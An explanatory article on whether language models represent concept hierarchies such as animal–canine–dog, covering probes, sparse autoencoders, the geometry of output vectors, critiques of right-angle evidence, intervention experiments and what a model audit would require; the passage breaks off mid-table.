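# Hierarchical concept structure in trained models and whether it can be audited

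## What would it mean for a model's concepts to form a hierarchy?

A concept hierarchy arranges categories from general to specific. For example, animals include canines, and canines include dogs. Biologists, librarians and dictionary makers have long built these hierarchies by hand. The neural networks behind chatbots and image recognition usually aren't given a hierarchy in training, but researchers look for one in the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.

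Whether a model's concepts form a hierarchy matters partly for practical reasons. People use categories to apply what they know to new cases. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a canine, for example, can guess a good deal about its teeth. The same kind of inference does harm when the category is a religion or a race and the guess is a stereotype. If an inspector could read a model's categories directly, they might find the harmful inference before it reached a user. How realistic that is depends first on what it means for a model to "have" a hierarchy, since the phrase covers several claims that need quite different evidence.

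### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A language model turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each compute a new list from the previous one. The list at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that stage, and the numbers in it are its activations. A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, so two representations can be close together or far apart, and a representation can move along a direction.

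Much research on concepts inside models assumes that a concept corresponds to such a direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

One hypothesis is that a model's activations h(x) on input x are roughly a weighted sum of fixed concept directions w. Each weight ρ(x) measures how far some property, such as "mentions a dog", holds of that input. The hypothesis may hold for some properties and fail for others.

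A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let some directions overlap. A reading along one of these directions then picks up traces of another concept. The smallest case in the survey puts two independent on-off concepts into a single dimension, pointing opposite ways. When both are present, they cancel, and the result looks the same as when neither is. The best linear reading recovers only half the variance of either concept, however rare the concepts are. A reading that also sets negative values to zero gets close to perfect recovery as the concepts become rarer, because they then seldom occur together. A concept can therefore be present even if it scores poorly on a linear test.

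The usual linear test is a probe, a small classifier that an experimenter trains to predict a label, such as "canine" or "not canine", from the activations alone. A probe reads the activations without changing them, so testing whether a direction affects what the model does requires an intervention. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction; for a direction w of length one, it replaces the activation vector h with h − (h·w)w. In both cases, the experimenter measures the change in the model's output.

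Probes need labels, and so they can only find what the experimenter already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, and it does so in two steps:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n + c

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adds a list of constants b, and sets every negative result to zero, which is all that ReLU does. The outcome z is a list that is usually much longer than h itself. The second line rebuilds the activations from the dictionary directions d₁ to d_n, plus a constant c. Each dictionary entry is a latent, active on an input when its z is above zero and silent otherwise. Training adjusts all these quantities to make

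‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_n|)

as small as possible. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to have many latents active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. (Some designs drop the penalty and simply cap the number of active latents.) Nothing in this objective refers to concepts, let alone to an order among them. What a latent stands for is something researchers work out afterwards, mostly by looking at the inputs that activate it.

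### Four animals and three categories

A dog, a wolf, a goldfish and a shark are enough to show the main kinds of hierarchy.

| | Canine | Fish | Pet | Has gills | Has a skeleton of bone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Wolf | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Goldfish | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shark | no | yes | no | yes | no (cartilage) |

With only "canine" and "fish" under "animal", the four animals form a tree, in which each has one parent and a single path to the top. Adding the category "pet" breaks the tree, because the dog now has two parents, canine and pet, and the goldfish also has two, fish and pet. "Pet" and "canine" overlap, but neither contains the other. The structure is still a hierarchy in a looser sense, a graph whose links all run from general to specific and never circle back. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use this looser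 definition in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and keep only the direct links, so if animal leads to canine and canine to dog, the graph needs no separate link from animal to dog. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, derives graphs of this sort from tables like the one above.

Properties can pass down the links in two ways. Under strict inheritance, whatever holds of a category holds of every member. Fish have gills, so the goldfish and the shark have gills. Under default inheritance, a member takes on the property unless something more specific overrides it. Fish have skeletons of bone, and so does the goldfish, but the shark has one of cartilage. In a tree, the statement attached to the more specific category should fairly clearly take precedence. When a concept has several parents, it may be unclear which statement should. The dog is both a canine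 and a pet, but canines mostly live in the wild and pets live with people, and neither category is more specific than the other.

Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, objected to the systems of his day that let any property be cancelled in a particular case. Treating properties as defaults in this way seems to suit untidy real categories, and it made three-legged elephants easy to represent. But he argued that it also made composite descriptions impossible, because their meaning depends on their parts and how the parts fit together. For example, if being a fish is only a default that an exception may cancel, then "a fish that someone keeps as a pet" no longer fixes what it applies to.

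The distinction also affects how experiments on models should be scored. A model that attributes gills to fish in general but not to sharks has made an error. Attributing bony skeletons to fish in general but not to sharks is correct, because sharks are an exception, yet a crude test of inheritance would count this as an error too.

### What "is a" leaves open

The link itself is ambiguous. Two years before his essay on defaults, Brachman had catalogued the common interpretations of "is a" in the knowledge-representation systems of the time. His conclusion in *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) was that meanings would be a lot clearer if designers broke the relation down into its components and built their systems from those. Burgun and Bodenreider (2001), in *Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain*, list six of his readings for links between two general concepts:

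- subset and superset (all dogs are among the canines)
- generalisation and specialisation
- kind-of
- conceptual containment, where the broader concept is part of the meaning of the narrower one
- role value restriction, which limits what may fill a role (a dog's owner is a person)
- set and prototype, which ties a set to a description of its typical member

These readings support different inferences. Burgun and Bodenreider give the example of a large medical vocabulary that classifies Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, as an autoimmune disease. It often is, but tuberculosis can also cause it. Since "is a" is supposed to be transitive, the vocabulary implies that the tuberculous form is autoimmune, which is false. The link meant "is generally a". A model trained on medical text could easily learn the same shortcut, and whether we call its hierarchy wrong depends on which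 relation we take the link to represent.

They also found concepts such as "livestock" and "domestic animals" placed directly under "animal", beside the biological kinds. These concepts, like "pet", describe an animal's role in relation to people. A goldfish released into a river is no longer a pet, but it is still a fish. "Male animal" posed a different problem, since sex is an essential property but divides animals along a different dimension from species.

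The ambiguity has carried over into work on neural networks. Grandien and colleagues study a broader relation than "is a kind of". They place "tennis racket" under "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis. They mainly require that the child's presence imply the parent's, so that when the latent for the racket is active, the latent for the sport is active too. Sparse autoencoders often violate this requirement through absorption, in which the parent's latent is inactive where the child's is active. The requirement is sensible for organising latents, but it does not establish that the parent's properties hold of the child.

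### WordNet as the yardstick

Judging whether a model's hierarchy is right requires another hierarchy to compare it with, and most experiments use the one in WordNet. WordNet is a lexical database of English that a group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. It groups words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each meaning, so "board" appears in one set with "plank" and in another with "committee". The database held about 95,600 word forms in some 70,100 sets at the time of *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993).

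In WordNet, one meaning belongs under another if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y", as they do for a maple and a tree, or a tree and a plant. Miller and colleagues write that a concept normally has a single parent, inherits all its parent's features, and adds at least one that sets it apart. The resulting structure is a tree with strict inheritance, or nearly so. "Dog" is an exception. *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the documentation for the programming library NLTK, shows it with two parents, canine and domestic animal.

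WordNet is useful to researchers because it is large and people compiled it without any particular model in mind, but they should be more cautious about treating it as a standard of truth. Burgun and Bodenreider followed the links upwards from "fever" in one version, through symptom, evidence, information and cognition, to "psychological feature". A model that sensibly grouped fever with states of the body would score worse when compared with that hierarchy. WordNet also orders meanings, while a model receives words, so before any comparison the experimenter has to decide which activations represent the animal and not some other sense of "dog".

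### Four claims about a hierarchy in a model

The claim that "the model has a hierarchy" is too vague to test, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model represented the four animals as perpendicular directions of equal length. A probe for "canine" would work perfectly, since it could add the readings for dog and wolf. But a probe for the arbitrary category "dog or shark" would work just as well, and dog would be as far from wolf as from goldfish.

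Suppose instead that each animal's representation were the sum of three perpendicular parts of length one: one for "animal", one for "canine" or "fish", and one specific to that animal. The dog would then lie at a distance of √2 (about 1.4) from the wolf and 2 from the goldfish. A probe along the line from goldfish to dog would also put the wolf on the dog's side and the shark on the goldfish's, even though neither was used to build it. In the first arrangement, the probe would give no basis for placing the wolf or the shark. Even in the second arrangement, the model's later layers might not use the "canine" part.

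Four claims therefore need separate support:

- The hierarchy can be decoded. Evidence for this would be a probe that assigns the right categories to animals left out of its training, and does clearly better than on arbitrary groupings.
- The hierarchy shapes the geometry. Here one would want distances and angles between representations that follow the taxonomy more closely than they follow the same taxonomy with its labels shuffled.
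- The model uses the hierarchy. The evidence has to come from intervention: ablating or steering the "canine" direction should change what the model predicts about dogs and wolves, in the way the hierarchy implies, and leave goldfish alone.
- Someone can find the hierarchy without knowing it beforehand. This would take a method without labels that returns the categories and the links between them, followed by a comparison with a taxonomy that the method had no access to.

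Shi and colleagues draw similar lines for single concepts. Their scale has six levels, from a concept that leaves some statistical trace in the activations to an account of the model's computation that correctly predicts results it was not fitted to. They stress that one level does not imply the next. Decoding can succeed where discovery fails, because one can sometimes read off a concept's value even when the data do not determine the underlying directions. A later layer may also use a concept whose value no decoder can reconstruct to the required precision. However, the scale grades evidence about one concept at a time, while a hierarchy is a claim about relations between concepts. Having good evidence for both "dog" and "canine" does not give us evidence for the link between them.

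### What an audit requires

An audit is a check by someone who did not build the model, against a stated standard and with a known error rate. Suppose a model has learned from news reports that dogs bite people and extends this to all pets, including goldfish. An auditor would have to say in advance which extensions of this kind count as faults. Along with the verdict, the auditor would need to report how often the procedure misses such a fault and how often it flags a sound model. Measuring these rates requires trials on models whose faults are already known, for instance because someone planted them. Without the rates, a striking picture of a model's concepts is worth following up, but nobody can say how much to rely on it.

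How much has to be true of the model depends on what the auditor already suspects. An auditor who suspects that the model has the category "pet" can train a probe for it, but one with no particular suspicion needs a method that can find the category without being told to look for it. In either case, a link between "pet" and "bites people" in the activations predicts little about the model's behaviour until an intervention shows that the model relies on that link.

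## Does the geometry of language models encode "is a kind of"?

In the invented example of the four animals, the dog's representation was a sum of perpendicular parts for "animal", "canine" and "dog". Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that real language models contain something close to this arrangement. They define what a concept's vector should do, prove that a hierarchy of such vectors must contain certain right angles, and then look for those angles in Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. The proofs are short and worth following, because critics object that most of the same right angles appear in meaningless data.

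### Word vectors and whitening

The proofs concern the last step of a language model, where it assigns a probability to each possible next word. By then the model has turned the text so far, x, into a list of numbers λ(x). It also stores a fixed vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, the word's output vector. (Strictly speaking, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which may be whole words or fragments.) A word becomes more probable the better its vector matches the text's:

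P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The log-odds between two words therefore depend only on the difference between their vectors:

log [P(dog | x) / P(cat | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(dog) − γ(cat))

This formula leaves a good deal of freedom. One can shift all the word vectors by the same amount γ₀ and stretch or shear them with any invertible matrix A, provided one applies the matching transformation to the text vectors:

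g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀)

ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

Changing A leaves every probability the same but can change the angles between word vectors. Two words at a right angle under one choice of A may be at 60 degrees under another, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. Anyone who wants to interpret an angle therefore has to justify a choice of A first.

Park and colleagues choose the matrix that whitens the word vectors:

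g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean(γ))

The covariance matrix Cov(γ) records how widely the word vectors spread in each direction and which coordinates rise and fall together. Whitening removes both patterns, so the vocabulary as a whole spreads equally in every direction. This choice is based on earlier work, which proposed that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes, should have perpendicular directions. Whitening estimates the transformation that makes them perpendicular. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also provides some practical support for whitening, reporting that features extracted from output vectors without it had no coherent meaning.

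### What a category's vector has to do

Park and colleagues treat a category as a set of output words. "Mammal" is the set of words such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", and it falls under "animal" because every word in it is also in the "animal" set. This subset relation is the simplest of the readings of "is a" that Burgun and Bodenreider list.

A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the text's vector makes animal words more likely and leaves other concepts unchanged. Those other concepts include anything that can vary independently of "animal", such as whether the word is English or French, and any distinction within the category. Adding the vector should therefore make words for mammals and birds more likely without changing the odds between them. If the odds shifted towards mammals, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

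It follows that every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, which is Theorem 4 in the paper. Consider "dog" and "cat". The choice between them is a distinction within "animal", so adding the animal vector v must not change their log-odds. By the formula for log-odds, the change is

v·(g(dog) − g(cat))

This has to be zero, so the two words have equal products with v. The same argument works for two words that are not animals, such as "table" and "France". For one animal word and one other word, the change has to be positive. That leaves only two possible values, a higher one for members and a lower one for everything else, and a suitable shift γ₀ makes the lower one zero. The length of v is still open, and Park and colleagues fix it so that

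v·g(y) = ‖v‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

Geometrically, if we project any animal word onto the line through v, it lands exactly on the tip of v.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that a penguin is exactly as much a bird as a robin is. Training is unlikely to produce exact equality. Park and colleagues expect the products to scatter slightly around the two values, with members and non-members still well separated.

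### Why a hierarchy produces right angles

Theorem 8 concerns the relation between a category and its parent. According to its first part, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal":

v(animal)·(v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

Subtracting the "animal" vector from the "mammal" vector leaves a difference vector that separates mammals from other animals. Because this distinction is within "animal", adding the animal vector must not affect it. Under the chosen geometry, this means the difference vector is at a right angle to the animal vector.

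The same result follows if we take the mammal vector to be the average of the vectors for mammal words. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so its vector has dot product ‖v(animal)‖² with v(animal), and so does the average. Since v(animal)·v(animal) is the same number, the dot product of v(animal) with v(mammal) − v(animal) is zero.

The other parts of the theorem extend the pattern:

- "Animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".
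- The difference between "animal" and "plant" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".
- The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "dog".

Each level of the taxonomy adds a component at right angles to those above it, so more specific categories have longer vectors. Siblings share their parent's component. If the components are all perpendicular and have length one, as in the four-animal example, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

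The theorem requires only that one set of words contain another. "Dog" could fall under both "canine" and "pet" and meet this condition for each, so these right angles cannot show whether the concepts form a tree or overlap.

### The test on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took categories from WordNet and collected all the words at any level beneath each one, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. For LLaMA-3-8B they report results on nouns only. When a category had several parents in WordNet, they used only one.

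They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for a direction along which the category's words lie far from the rest of the vocabulary and close to one another, as Theorem 4 requires. They then projected the remaining 30% of the words onto the vector, on a scale where the theorem predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the vectors among the words, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "Tuesday", and repeated the procedure. The held-out words then averaged close to 0.

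This is good evidence that the output vectors for words in a category share something that a linear method can learn from some words and recognise in others. The test may have been easy in one respect, because the word lists contain several forms of the same word, so "dog" could be in the 70% and "Dogs" in the 30%. Holding out whole branches, such as all the canines when fitting "mammal", would have been harder.

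Park and colleagues also tested how adding a vector changes word probabilities. Adding the contrast between "plant" and "animal", scaled to length one, raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The average change in the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words was only −0.06, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2, so the odds for individual pairs must often have shifted by a factor of two or more.

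This test gives weaker evidence about whether the model uses the animal direction than the interventions described earlier would. The change in log-odds equals v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) for every input, so we can calculate it from the same word vectors that supplied v, without running any text through the model. The result does not show whether the earlier layers ever produce text vectors that vary along the animal direction.

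Finally, they measured the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child. It was close to 0 across the hierarchy, as Theorem 8 predicts, but only with whitening.

### Bleggs and rubes

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a right angle is weak evidence, because nearly all pairs of vectors are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening makes this worse by removing correlations among the word vectors. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors perpendicular or nearly so, whatever their original directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists such observations among those that have weakened earlier claims about perpendicular concepts.

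An invented taxonomy shows how the right angles can arise without meaning. Suppose a vocabulary has six words, a to f, whose vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. We call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and divide the bleggs into lants (a), nants (b) and blips (c).

Theorem 4 asks for a blegg vector whose product with a, b and c equals its own squared length, and whose product with d, e and f is zero. The vector t(a + b + c) has a product of t with each blegg and a squared length of 3t². The two are equal when t = 1/3, so

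v(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3

The vector for "lant" is simply a, and the step from parent to child is

v(lant) − v(blegg) = (2a − b − c)/3

Its product with v(blegg) is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0, so "blegg" and "lant" satisfy Theorem 8 even though neither word means anything. If the parent were the unscaled sum a + b + c, the product would be −2 and the vectors would not be perpendicular.

The same thing happens with any nested sets of words whose vectors are perpendicular. If the parent set has N words and the child is any subset of them, the dot product of their average vectors is 1/N. This is also the squared length of the parent's average vector, so the step from the parent's average to the child's is perpendicular to the parent's average.

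Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but near-perpendicularity seems to be enough in practice. When critics ran Park and colleagues' code on categories of random, unrelated objects, they found much the same right angles, and they found them again with untrained output vectors. Words for joy were also nearly perpendicular to sadness, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

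The objection also applies to another of Park and colleagues' results, in which a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms the corners of a solid shape. A handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form such a shape too.

### How far the controls answer the objection

Park and colleagues acknowledge that high dimensions make right angles cheap, and they include controls for this. In one, they replaced each category's true parent with a random category. The cosine was then far from 0, which they took as a sign that high dimensionality alone does not explain the result. Lee and colleagues point out that this contrast is nearly trivial. If r is the random parent's vector, c is the child's, and the two are almost perpendicular, then

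r·(c − r) ≈ −‖r‖²

which cannot be close to zero. For vectors of equal length, the cosine comes to about −0.7 whatever the words mean.

The shuffled vectors are a more useful control, but the result depends on which words go into the estimates:

| Words used to estimate each vector | Real word vectors | Shuffled word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All the words in the category | cosine close to 0 | cosine close to 0 |
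| A separate random 70% for each category | cosine close to 0 | cosine about −0.2 |

The first row shows the blegg result. The child's words are a subset of the parent's, and this alone produces the right angle, as an appendix to the paper shows for random vectors. In the second row, the sample for "mammal" is no longer a subset of the sample for "animal", and the right angle remains only with the real vectors. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angle reflects meaning, since a cosine of −0.2 is far from what chance would give in so many dimensions.

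This control separates a trained model from noise, but it seems to detect the same thing as the test on held-out words. About 30% of the words in the child's sample are missing from the parent's. If word vectors are perpendicular, a missing word has a dot product of zero with the parent's vector, which pulls the cosine below zero. With simple averages as category vectors, the expected cosine is around −0.2 when the parent has two or three times as many words as the child.

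In the real model, the animal vector also fits animal words that were not used to estimate it, so their products with it are still close to the expected value. The right angle then follows from the quick calculation for averages. The shuffled control therefore answers the objection directly for the existence of category vectors, but only indirectly for the right angles.

The right angles are also weak evidence about the child category. Suppose the parent is still "animal", but the child is all animals whose names begin with a letter from A to M. These words should have the same product with the animal vector as other animal words do, so the step from "animal" to this arbitrary child would also be perpendicular to the animal vector. To show that the geometry distinguishes "mammal" from an arbitrary group of animals, one would have to shuffle words among the subcategories of "animal" while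 keeping "animal" intact. Park and colleagues do not report such a control.

Comparing siblings gives better evidence that the hierarchy shapes the geometry. In Gemma, noun categories that are close in WordNet tended to have similar vectors. After shuffling, parent and child vectors still resembled each other because the categories share words, but sibling vectors were nearly perpendicular. "Mammal" and "bird" share few if any words, so their similarity in the real model must come from the word vectors. A hierarchy would produce this similarity, but a looser relatedness of meaning could as well. The right angles may not require a language model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports the same parent–child pattern in vectors derived from word co-occurrence alone.

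The choice of whitening also matters only for Theorem 8, which concerns angles between category vectors, and these angles depend on A. Theorem 4 concerns the product of a word vector and a vector added to the text, which is the same for every choice of A.

Angles other than 90 degrees can carry meaning too. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models without whitening. Many of these directions were far from perpendicular, and the cosines between them closely followed the correlations between the same scales in a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. Steering a word along one direction also changed the model's ratings on others, roughly in proportion to the cosine, so pushing a word towards "beautiful" could also make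 the model more likely to describe it as "soft". The study covers contrasts rather than categories, but its results are a reason to be careful with whitening, which can make opposites look unrelated.

### Hyperbolic space

Some researchers look for hierarchies in hyperbolic space, where the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius. The number of nodes in a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so a large tree fits into a few hyperbolic dimensions with little distortion. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier embedding of WordNet's mammals, in five hyperbolic dimensions, was nearly perfect. Its own method reproduces all 1,182 entries exactly in three dimensions, using the flat spacetime of special relativity. Both methods arrange points to fit known child–parent pairs, so they show that these spaces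 can hold such a hierarchy, but they are no evidence that language models arrange their concepts this way. The evidence from models is mixed. Park and colleagues found no connection to hyperbolic geometry, while *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites measurements in which the token vectors of several models are strongly tree-like. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final layers of ten models are usually more tree-like than the middle ones. However, many of its values exceed 0.5, the maximum that its formula allows, and it compares the tokens within a prompt rather than categories and their members. Like the right angles, a tree-like result can also come from random vectors. Random vectors of similar length in high dimensions are nearly equidistant, and equidistant points count as perfectly tree-like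 because they could be the leaves of a tree with a single branching point.

### Inside the network

Park and colleagues' proofs rely on the formula for the model's final step, and their way of choosing A works only for that step. Lee and colleagues warn against using the results to support claims about earlier layers. The method also needs each member of a category to be a single token, which rules out names such as "Babe Ruth". Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) developed Linear Hierarchical Encoding, a method without either restriction, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*.

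The researchers used five taxonomies, covering places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, in which each entry has one parent. The relation between an entry and its parent varies. Osaka is part of Japan, while Babe Ruth is an individual baseball player. The organism taxonomy is the clearest example of kinds grouped under broader kinds.

For each model, the researchers kept only the entries whose parent the model could pick in a multiple-choice question, so the scores cover only parents the model could already identify. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of 27,971 places at the lowest level, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics.

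The method approximates the model's computation from child to parent with a linear map between two layers. Let s be the activations at an earlier layer for the last token of the child's name, and o the activations at a later layer for the parent's name. A small change in s produces some change in o, and a matrix can describe how one depends on the other near a given input. Averaging this matrix over eight training examples gives W. With a constant b, the map is

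o ≈ Ws + b

Each taxonomy has a separate map for each level, so the step from Osaka to Japan uses a different matrix from the step from Japan to Eastern Asia. Running the map backwards gives a direction in the earlier layer for each parent:

v(parent) = average of W†(o − b), rescaled to length one

Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its k strongest dimensions.

Sakata and colleagues then calculated two scores. The first, accuracy, is the share of test entries whose activations have their largest product with the correct parent's vector. For the second, which they call causality, they subtracted the original parent's vector from the child's activations at every layer, added a different parent's vector, and counted a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

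They trained and tested on different branches. For places, for example, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Park and colleagues' test lacked this harder kind of split.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two simpler methods for comparison, were as follows:

| | Places | Topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
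| Accuracy: Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy: linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy: average of the children | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Interventions: Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Interventions: linear classifier | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Interventions: average of the children | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

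The new method did better throughout, even though the linear classifier had seen some of the test data in training. This supports the claim that one can decode child–parent links from the middle layers, including links for multi-word names. It does not show whether an auditor could discover a hierarchy, because the experimenters supplied the taxonomy, as Park and colleagues did.

Decoded links may also fail to form a coherent hierarchy, because each level has its own vectors and nothing in the method keeps the answers consistent across levels. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method returned India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region. It correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, but returned "fish" instead of "mammal" at the next level.

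Sakata and colleagues varied k to see how many dimensions the method needs. The scores peaked at roughly 150 to 250, in models whose activations have between about 3,000 and 5,000 dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B they chose 160 of 4,096, or about 4%. The information about "is a kind of" is therefore fairly concentrated, but still spread over far more than one direction.

The relevant dimensions also differ between taxonomies. When Sakata and colleagues fitted the map on one taxonomy and tested it on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but interventions succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of taxonomies. This may be because the vector for "Japan" contains the model's own representation of Japan. Even a poorly suited map might leave that vector closer to Osaka than other countries' vectors are, without giving a direction that changes the model's answer.

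Despite these differences, they argue that the hierarchies have a similar overall shape. They compared the sets of parent vectors using a statistic that tracks how clusters merge and loops form as points farther and farther apart are connected. The average difference between two taxonomies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a taxonomy and nouns from ordinary text. But the taxonomy vectors had been through the fitted maps, averaging and rescaling, while the noun vectors came directly from the model, so the processing may explain some of the gap.

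### What the interventions show about use

Sakata and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence that the model uses this geometry than Park and colleagues' calculation, because the edited activations pass through the rest of the model. After one such edit, Llama 3.1 8B classified Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player. A similar edit failed to make it classify LeBron James as a tennis player.

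The success rate of the interventions varied widely between models. On entries that all four models had answered correctly, the method decoded the right parent for 80% of organisms in Qwen3 14B, the largest model, but only 12% of the interventions worked. In Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, the figures were 90% and 65%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind Qwen3 14B's answers may not be linear. An auditor who looked only at the decoding scores would have greatly overestimated how much the decoded directions affect that model's answers.

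Success rates also depended on the wording of the prompt. The main experiments asked the model to choose a parent from a list of options. When the prompts were instead simple sentences of the form "X is a Y", the success rate for people in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 67% to 82%, and the linear classifier's rate rose from 46% to 73%. A low success rate may therefore partly reflect the question or the method, and does not prove that a model makes no use of a category.

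A high success rate also doesn't prove that the model uses the category as a hierarchy implies. The vector for "soccer player" comes from the model's representation of that name, and the experiment measures the probability of the same name. The edit could therefore work by making the name more probable, without affecting any other answer about Hank Aaron. If the model relied on the category more broadly, its answers about his equipment and the rules of his sport should change too, while its answer about his place of birth should stay the same. The success score can't detect these other changes because it compares only the probabilities of the old and new parents.

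## Why would training on text produce a hierarchy?

Most text never states taxonomic facts, such as that a dog is a canine, yet the output vectors of Gemma-2B partly follow WordNet's hierarchy of word meanings. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart argue that this pattern comes from how often words appear near one another. If they are right, the hierarchy reflects how people write, which is not always a good guide to which categories things belong to.

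### From neighbouring words to vectors

The theory starts from word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives every word one fixed vector based on the words around it. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j their individual probabilities. If the words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. Nava and Wyart measure the departure from this with

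M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)]

M is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they occur together three times that often, and never more than 2. Earlier research showed that a simplified version of word2vec learns vectors whose dot products match M as closely as possible, so the pattern in M determines the geometry of the vectors.

Nava and Wyart assume that M depends only on the number of links between the two words in WordNet, apart from random variation that the proofs ignore. They also assume that M is positive and shrinks as the number of links grows.

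They checked this on English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 positions apart after deleting everything except WordNet nouns. The average value of M at a distance of d links was roughly

1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

so each extra link reduces it by about 70%. On this curve, a word and its parent have a value of about 0.57, and two siblings about 0.17. These are averages, with 5,000 sampled pairs per distance, and the reported error bars describe how precise the average is. They don't tell us how far a particular pair, such as "dog" and "wolf", may lie from it.

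### The four animals again

Suppose the dog, wolf, goldfish and shark have these values of M:

| | Dog | Wolf | Goldfish | Shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wolf | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Goldfish | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shark | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of weights, one per animal, that changes only in scale when we multiply it by the table. The scale factor is its eigenvalue. For example, give the canines a weight of 1 and the fish a weight of −1. The dog's row then yields 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The wolf's row also yields 1.2, and the two fish yield −1.2, so the weights have all grown by the same factor. The full set is:

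| Weights (dog, wolf, goldfish, shark) | What they separate | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | nothing (common to all four) | 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | canines from fish | 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | dog from wolf | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | goldfish from shark | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

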